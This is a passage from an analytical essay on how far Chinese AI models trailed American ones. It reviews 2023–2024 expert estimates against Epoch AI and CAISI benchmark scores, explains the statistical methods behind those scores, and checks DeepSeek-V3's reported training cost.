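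Researchers in China were also pessimistic. In Liu (2023), *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*, Qiu Xipeng, who led a language-model project at Fudan University, said that Chinese models would not match ChatGPT as productivity tools "for months". The article also put them one to two generations behind OpenAI. Nobody can confidently convert that gap into months, because GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3 but less than four months after the first ChatGPT.

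### Estimates made in 2024

Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba, said in a podcast released on 3 April 2024 that China was two years behind the US in AI, as Le reported in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) quoted him as saying that China was "probably two years behind the top" language models, partly because of American restrictions on chips. The podcast's host ran Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned almost 2% of Alibaba, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair*. Tsai was talking to a shareholder, so he had little obvious reason to belittle his company's work.

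Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has probably given more public estimates than anyone else. In an undated interview on his own website, given after his first trip to China in three years, he said the country was two to three years behind. On 7 May 2024 he told Bloomberg that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his world (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, he gave four reasons in interviews that month: China was short of chips, had less text in its own language to train on, had a weak economy that foreign investors were leaving, and put its effort into profitable applications.

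A month later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the future of AI. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, distinguishes China's current models from its future capacity more clearly than any other source here. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and noted that one of the better ones, Yi-34B, had almost the same design as a model Meta had released openly. But he thought it was a mistake to dismiss China, because its chipmakers could already produce chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He expected China to compete by building larger computing clusters and stealing American algorithms.

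Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, produced the most systematic estimate of 2024, though it compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. TIME reported in November that Epoch had analysed hundreds of models released since 2018 and concluded that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed one. Epoch's main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The estimate is relevant because R1 was an open model.

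Later that month Schmidt reversed himself. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he told an audience at Harvard on 18 November that the United States was falling behind China. He cited China's electricity supply and subsidies, and said that Chinese companies seemed to have gathered enough chips after all. He said that he and other experts had thought restricting hardware would hold China back, and that "it worked for a while". In a Bloomberg interview, apparently from about the same time, he was more careful, saying that China had either caught up or was very close behind. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and was "now wrong". He said that in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released models, including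 Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones.

### The scores

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's scores also give a gap for particular dates, by pairing a Chinese model with an earlier American model of about the same ability. Three pairs cover the period of these estimates:

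- Yi-34B, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, scored 117.3 in November 2023. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 116.6 and was 11 months older.
- DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 in May 2024. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and was 14 months older.
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.3 in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 128.5 and was four months older.

The differences within each pair are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V2 a range of 118 to 128, for example. The gaps could therefore be wrong by several months. Nobody had these scores in 2023 or 2024. The last column of the table uses whichever of the three pairs is closest in time to each estimate.

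| Date | Who | What they claimed | In months | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao | Best models "not far behind" | No figure | 11 |
| May 2023 | Qiu Xipeng | No parity "for months" | No figure | 11 |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years | 24–36 or more | 11 |
| June 2023 | Jeffrey Ding | One and a half to two years to match GPT-3 | 18–24 | 11 |
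| June 2023 | Asterisk's interviewer | "Maybe a year" | 12 | 11 |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | Two years | 24 | 14 |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years | 24–36 | 14 |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Level with second-tier American laboratories at best | No figure | 14 |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Open models a year behind closed ones | 12 | 4 |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt, at Harvard | United States behind | Below 0 | 4 |
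| Late 2024 | Eric Schmidt, on Bloomberg | Caught up or very close | About 0 | 4 |

On this measure, every estimate of two years or more was too long by at least ten months. Schmidt described the American lead as an eternity on 7 May 2024. According to Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model about as good as GPT-4, was released the same day. Six months later, at Harvard, he underestimated the American lead, since the best models were still American.

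A different index supports the main result. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open models with the first closed model to reach the same level. Its widest gap is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3. Epoch's scores place V3 much closer to the frontier, but neither measure shows a gap near two years.

Epoch's November 2024 estimate is harder to score. It described Llama 3.1 fairly, but later scores suggest that Llama may not have been the best open model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.3 against Llama's 127.8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. TIME suggested that the gap might shrink if Meta released its next model openly, and it did shrink, but because of DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, in December o1 still led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on hard science questions and by 29 points on difficult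 mathematics problems. R1 came out the next month and scored 139.3 on the index, against 142.3 for o1.

### Whether "two or three years" meant something else

Toner, Xiao and Ding have the best defence, because a lag can be measured in two ways. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and a forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In October 2021 the Chinese company Inspur released Yuan 1.0, which had used slightly more training compute than GPT-3. If no Chinese model of June 2023 was much better than that, China then had roughly what the United States had had in May 2020, a backward-looking gap of three years. That gap is compatible with the fact that China had taken about a year and a half to match GPT-3 and would need only 11 more months to match GPT-4.

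This defence justifies the number if Ernie Bot really was as poor as its reviewers said, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. The essay told Americans not to worry about "an imminent Chinese surge", which is a claim about the future. It compared China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if they did. That may be correct, but it was never tested because American companies didn't slow down. However, a cyclist in a slipstream can stay very close to the leaders, so the comparison gave no reason to expect a gap of years.

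The same defence is much weaker for the estimates made in 2024. When Tsai spoke in April, China had Yi-34B, which was about as good as the 16-month-old GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-V2 then narrowed the backward-looking gap to 14 months. Tsai also could not say he had meant chips or money, because he had explicitly referred to the top models.

Schmidt's estimate was evidently about models, since he changed his mind because of new Chinese models and said he had never thought such models possible. His position would be easier to defend if he had meant only chips, investment and training text. Those are ingredients of future models, and a country could be years behind in them while its current models were close.

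Someone defending the two-year gap could also cite Heim and Huang's point about unreleased American systems. But the gap would grow from 14 months to 24 only if American companies were withholding models ten months ahead of the ones they sold, while Chinese companies withheld nothing. Nobody in the table made this argument at the time.

The estimates by Schmidt and Tsai therefore meet most of the definition of an assessment failure. Schmidt's range excluded the measured gap, Tsai gave no range, and better evidence was available, since anyone could download Yi-34B and compare it with GPT-3.5. But both estimates were remarks in interviews, and it would be unfair to judge them as if an agency had spent months on them.

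Correcting the error would not have prevented the surprise. A careful analyst who measured the gap at 14 months in the summer of 2024 would have expected a Chinese equivalent of o1, which was released that September, around November 2025. R1 appeared ten months before that. To allow for R1's early arrival, the analyst would have needed either a wide range or a reason to think the gap was about to shrink, and that reason was hard to see before Qwen2.5 came out, in the same month as o1.

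### Who was right early

The most accurate estimate of 2023 was "maybe a year", which Asterisk's interviewer was repeating from other people. It was within a few months of the measured gap, but it came with no reasons, so readers could not tell that it was better than the longer estimates published that month. Ding and Xiao did give reasons for saying that China was not far behind, but their reasons depended on a comparison with models that GPT-4 had already made obsolete.

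Aschenbrenner was right about the models of the time and right to warn against complacency. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek-V2 was about level with GPT-4 in June 2024, but OpenAI and Google had since moved on, so "second tier" was a reasonable description. He was less accurate about how China would compete. He thought Western laboratories would be well ahead in algorithms unless China stole their methods, with an advantage possibly equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. DeepSeek instead came close with a small cluster and improvements that it published itself.

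Schmidt's Bloomberg remark was probably the best assessment before R1. He looked at new models, admitted that they contradicted his view, and said what had changed. But the remark came very late, after he had been wrong for at least half a year. The New York Times had run the headline that Ferguson later cited, about China closing the gap, in July. Others had praised DeepSeek's models by then, as Institutional Investor noted, but praise for a model is not an estimate of the gap between countries.

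Ding later admitted his mistake, which was rare in this debate. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," he told Gordon (2025) in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*. He dated the change to autumn 2024, when Chinese companies were closing the gap in open models by making smaller models that they could train more efficiently. The release of Qwen2.5 that September fits his account.

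Ding admitted that he had misjudged China's ability to make advanced models. He could instead have pointed to his long-held argument about diffusion, which R1 did not test. He argues that a country's strength depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. China looked weak at this in 2023, when about 100 of its universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States.

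In a 2023 essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that China's heavy AI rules could seriously hold back its companies, and that this was one reason the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up during that time. The rules evidently did not stop Chinese companies, which undermines the essay's forecast but supports its case for regulation. If strict rules did not keep China from catching up, lighter ones might not cause the United States to fall behind.

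### Why these estimates are not a fair sample

The table gives the impression that most experts expected a gap of two years or more, which may be misleading. After January 2025, writers looking for examples of overconfidence had good reason to repeat Schmidt's "eternity" and little reason to look for people who had said "about a year" and been roughly right. Journalists also quote famous people more often than specialists. Schmidt accounts for three of the eleven rows, so his changes of mind greatly affect the overall picture. The table is also far from complete. It omits, for instance, the comparisons of American and Chinese AI that the think tank ITIF and Stanford's AI Index published in 2024.

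The estimates are not independent either. Toner, Xiao and Ding relied on conversations with Chinese researchers, Schmidt formed his view after visiting China, and Tsai ran a Chinese company. They may all have been hearing the same pessimism from the same few laboratories. If so, their agreement provides little more evidence than one of their estimates would alone. People in those laboratories also had reason to stress their difficulties, since Liu's sources named raising money as one of the obstacles to catching up.

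Many estimates came from people who were arguing for a policy, which could bias them in either direction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones overtake them. Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in March 2021 recommended $40 billion of spending as a "modest down payment", according to Fortune (2023). He also wrote *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. An article in China Leadership Monitor criticises that report as an example of the tendency to exaggerate China's challenge by judging the country on its research.

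It was reasonable for the sceptics of 2023 to distrust new announcements from Chinese laboratories, because they had watched people proclaim Chinese breakthroughs, such as WuDao 2.0, that came to nothing. Ding was still warning against such exaggeration before the 2024 presidential election, in ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. By 2024, however, people could test the Chinese models directly instead of relying on their distrust of exaggerated claims.

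Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus offer better evidence because they set a precise question with a deadline and record each person's probability before the answer is known. A standard measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a platform had asked in October 2024 whether a Chinese company would match o1 by the end of January. If R1 counted as a match, a forecast of 20% would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one of 60% would score 0.16. A fair test would compare average scores across every such question about Chinese models, including those with unsurprising outcomes. None of the eleven estimates in the table could be included, because none came with a probability.

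## How the gap between models is measured

Testers estimate a gap of 11 or 14 months by turning benchmark results into scores and then converting the scores into months. Both steps involve choices, and reasonable ones put R1 anywhere from one month to a little over four months behind the best American models on sale.

### From test results to a single score

The two organisations whose measurements matter most here, Epoch and a US government office, both borrow from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Averaging each model's results doesn't work because developers run different models on different benchmarks, and five extra points on an easy test mean less than five on a hard one. A benchmark also stops being useful once every good model scores near 100%.

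The government office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory. Every model has a capability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals a task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower.

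CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks this way, giving equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

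CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

### How Epoch's index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar equation, but for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

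expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore reveals more about models close to its own level and less about much weaker or stronger ones, which all score near 0% or 100%.

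Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports a 90% range for every other model, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very low nor very high.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out the original version of the method. The method uses average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though the models had not changed.

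They also concede that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, though the fitted equation explains about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at quite different things, which is a problem for any claim that a Chinese model has "matched" an American one.

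### How far behind R1 was

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so old scores change. In the data it used in September 2026, R1 scores 139.7 and o1 scores 142.7, each 0.4 points higher than in the version quoted earlier. The American leader before o1 was o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, which scores 136.6. R1 is almost exactly halfway between o1-mini and o1, and no American model that led at its release had the same score as R1.

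In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes four ways around this problem. One can measure the lag from the next better model, which makes it too short, or from the next weaker one, which makes it too long. One can also fit a smooth line through the leading models or interpolate between two of them. The results for R1, released on 20 January 2025, are as follows.

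| Counting from | Date | R1's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| o1, which R1 had not reached | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 |
| The day Epoch's trend line passes R1's score | Mid-November 2024 | 2.2 |
| The interpolated point between o1-mini and o1 | 31 October 2024 | 2.7 |
| o1-mini, which R1 had passed | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 |

The American frontier rose 6.0 points in the 96 days between o1-mini and o1. R1 was 3.1 points above o1-mini, or 51% of the way, which by interpolation corresponds to 49 days after o1-mini's release on 12 September. This method simplifies by treating capability as rising steadily between the two releases, but it probably gives the fairest single figure. Epoch also lists an earlier publication date for o1, 5 December, which would make the gap 2.9 months.

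R1's score is uncertain too. Epoch's 90% range for it is 137.3 to 140.8, which puts the interpolated lag between 2.1 and 3.9 months, assuming the two American scores are exact. The range for o1-mini reaches 138.0 and overlaps R1's, so R1 may have been no better than o1-mini, in which case it was at least 4.3 months behind. The ranges for R1 and o1 do not quite overlap, so DeepSeek's claim to have matched o1 was slightly exaggerated on this measure.

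A lag of under three months is shorter than the four-month minimum that Epoch AI published for the whole period since 2023 because Epoch counts differently. It finds the most recent leading American model that the Chinese model had matched, treating scores within one point as equal, and counts from that model's release without interpolating. This gives just over four months for both R1 (130 days) and Qwen3-Thinking (about 122 days), an Alibaba model from July 2025 that had matched a Gemini model from March. Comparing an interpolated lag for one model with Epoch's published lag for another can therefore suggest a change that didn't happen.

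A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. R1's shortfall of 3.0 points against o1 equals about two and a half months at the faster pace and six at the slower one. A Chinese laboratory could therefore stay the same number of points behind and still appear to be catching up in months, only because American progress had sped up.

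Some revisions are larger than R1's. In Epoch's earlier data, the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of V3 shared a score of 136.5. In the later data they have separate scores, and the December version's is 133.1, a drop equal to nearly three months of progress at the recent pace. That version now falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released six months before it, and o1-mini.

That is close to Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months. His account of a steady trend fits China as a whole less well. The lag had already fallen from 14 months in May 2024 to about four that September, so most of the narrowing came before R1. The scores are uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a fall of ten months.

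All these figures are backward-looking. The forward-looking gap, from R1's release until a Chinese model reached o1's level, was longer. R1-0528 came within a point of o1 after four months, in May 2025, and Qwen3-Thinking passed it after six, in July, so the length of the gap depends on whether a near miss counts. Nobody could have measured this gap in January 2025. A forecaster would have had to guess how quickly DeepSeek and Alibaba would improve, and policymakers need the same kind of guess when they ask how long a lead will last.

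### What CAISI found

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks that covered security and censorship as well as ability. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

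In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The results page lists scores for all these models. The table shows a selection of them as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
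| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real programs) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |

V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by less than one point in academic knowledge and by more than 33 points in hacking. R1 had the same weakness to a greater degree. It answered exam questions nearly as well as GPT-5 but repaired only a quarter of the faulty programs. These results show that R1 lagged mostly on long practical tasks, in which a model has to use tools and correct its own mistakes. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so the figures don't measure how far behind R1 was in January 2025.

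CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It still scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and hacking tasks, but it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on a test drawn from a Stanford mathematics competition.

The evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was the one in which CAISI estimated a lag behind American models. In DeepSeek's technical report, which used benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was about as good as the leading American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

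| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs; non-public) | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles; non-public) | 46 | 63 | Not given | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Three mathematics tests | 96–97 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–100 |

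DeepSeek does not seem to have inflated its scores. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. The estimates of a two-month gap and an eight-month gap differ mainly because they were based on different tests.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

V4 Pro is clearly behind Opus 4.6 on only four of the nine benchmarks, and is ahead or within a point on the other five. On three of the four, shown in the top rows of the table, it trails by 14 to 17 points. The eight-month lag therefore depends heavily on these three tests, and a critic could object to each. Outsiders can't inspect the questions in PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 set. CAISI built PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and used the statistical model to estimate the score for the rest.

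But removing those three tests would leave a poor measure of the gap. All four models score at least 90% in mathematics, so the mathematics tests barely separate them, and their GPQA-Diamond scores are also close to the maximum. Differences between strong models show up only on tests that strong models still fail. Keeping test questions secret also prevents developers from training models on them. The main weakness is that readers have to trust that CAISI designed the private tests well.

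The choice of domains is harder to defend as neutral. CAISI gives cybersecurity a fifth of the total weight, as much as mathematics or the natural sciences. A security agency would probably find that reasonable, but a hospital or a school might give cybersecurity no weight. No list of domains is correct for every purpose, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a separate score for each subject. Developers also select benchmarks, usually in their own favour. When Moonshot launched its next large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. According to scaling01, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or the handling of long documents.

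SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) estimated the American lead at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric. It also compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

CAISI also has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and it ran the 2025 evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires it to study Chinese models. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". It would be awkward for an office in his department to report that DeepSeek had caught up.

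In its V4 evaluation, CAISI says it committed to the benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This rules out the crudest kind of bias, running many tests and publishing only those unflattering to DeepSeek, but CAISI could still have chosen areas where American models were known to be strong. It had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's largest deficits were in hacking and software. Both are sensible things to test, but committing to a suite in advance is not enough to establish that it was balanced.

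Agreement with other testers is better evidence. Epoch, which uses a different statistical model, scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, which puts V4 Pro eight and a half months behind under Epoch's one-point rule. This result is not fully independent of CAISI's, because some of the same benchmarks feed into both, but Epoch is not a government body and does not answer to politicians. CAISI has also reported smaller gaps since. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model level with an American one six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), although Britain, as an American ally, is not a neutral party either.

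The eight-month estimate is for DeepSeek, and China's lag may differ. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.0 and is about six and a half months behind by the same rule. The two models' ranges overlap, so either could be the better one. In 2025 many people treated DeepSeek as representative of the whole Chinese industry. Because China has several strong laboratories, relying on one of them can make an estimate of the national gap wrong by a couple of months.

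### Asking people which answer they prefer

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates models using visitors' votes instead of fixed tests. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The calculation resembles CAISI's, but with a rival model in place of the task, so a model's probability of winning depends on the difference between the two models' ratings.

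Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used these ratings in its 2025 edition to report that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Percentages are a poor measure of this lead because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing the predicted votes. With ratings near 1,400, a 1.7% lead is about 24 points, so voters would choose the American model about 53% of the time.

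Just after R1 came out, then, people chatting with the best Chinese and American models found them almost equal. This is compatible with R1's poor results on software repair, because visitors can quickly judge a letter or an explanation but seldom check whether a model can fix a fault in a large program. Voters may also reward a pleasant style. Arena's advantages are that its questions are new and no government or developer picks them. It probably reflects ordinary users' impressions of R1 in January 2025 better than CAISI's tests do, but it is a weak guide to how many months behind a laboratory is. Kimi K3 led an Arena ranking for web-page design in July 2026 while remaining months behind on the ECI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index leaves out such rankings because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

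### Contamination, effort and unreleased models

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a model towards the style of a well-known benchmark without copying its questions. Either makes a model score higher on public tests than on new ones.

Models can look weaker on tests their developers haven't seen, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem to be an example. Z.ai, the Beijing company that built the model, placed its programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which no developer had seen. V4 Pro also did worse on PortBench, scoring 44% compared with 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified.

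GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same overall ability as V4 Pro, also dropped, scoring 73% and 41%. If contamination explains V4 Pro's drop, it presumably explains this one too, so V4 Pro's drop alone doesn't show that Chinese companies in particular train for the test. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones, whatever their country.

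A reasoning model's score also depends partly on how much computing the tester allows, because it usually does better if it can write more before answering. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, including different levels of thinking effort. CAISI sets every model to its maximum effort, but limits the total text it may process on long programming and hacking tasks. Epoch's approach comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, however much computing it uses. CAISI's gives a fairer comparison at equal effort, and lowers the scores of models that need many attempts. Small details such as the wording of questions also affect scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used the wording that Z.ai recommended. A tester who knows one developer's models better than another's could unintentionally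 create an apparent lag of a month or two.

Every gap in this section is based on public release dates, as are the gaps used to score the forecasts. Heim and Huang's warning about private American systems applies to all these gaps. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 in Epoch's data was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. That is nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. The 13-month figure assumes that the version OpenAI announced was about as good as the one it released.

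Secrecy affects the two kinds of gap differently. A stronger model hidden in an American laboratory lengthens the forward-looking gap, because Chinese companies have further to go. It doesn't change R1's backward-looking gap, which depends only on when American laboratories first reached R1's level. OpenAI must have finished o1-mini some time before releasing it, and that interval should be added to the backward-looking gap, though outsiders rarely know how long it was. DeepSeek's dates need the same kind of correction, since it previewed R1 two months before releasing the model.

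## What the DeepSeek models cost to train

DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for less than $6 million probably alarmed investors more than any benchmark score did. The figure seems right for the single training run it covers. Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of that run with American companies' total spending on AI.

### The $5.576 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the total cost by multiplying the combined hours that DeepSeek's H800 chips spent training the final version of V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

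| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which makes V3 follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. According to the technical report's introduction, the total also leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see the effect.

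Many people repeated the number without the warning. The day after the market fell, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the figure almost certainly covered only the marginal cost and excluded data centres, chip purchases and a large technical staff (Sheehan and Winter-Levy). Mok thought it unfair to compare a few weeks of chip use with what American companies pay to build their data centres. Amodei rejected the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Comparing one training run with another is the right method, and it makes V3 several times cheaper rather than hundreds of times.

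A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, asked why investors expected Nvidia's revenue to be so large if a leading model cost only $10 million to $100 million to train. Companies use most of their chips for other things, chiefly experiments and answering users' questions. A cheap final training run is therefore weak evidence of how many chips the industry will buy, which the investors who sold Nvidia's shares needed to estimate.

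### Whether the figure is believable

Outsiders can check the chip-hours roughly, using an approximation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also rely on:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so

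6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip over 2.664 million chip-hours. An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek would have used about 35% of the maximum. This is ordinary for a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. DeepSeek did many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and the rate is even less remarkable when measured against that higher limit. A rate of 90% would have been good reason to suspect that some hours were missing from the count.

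Other developers' training runs give a similar rate. In the table, the chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The other figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which compares models that governments might use or build. Apertus is an open Swiss model.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training text | Chip-hours | FLOP per chip-hour |
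|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.66 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

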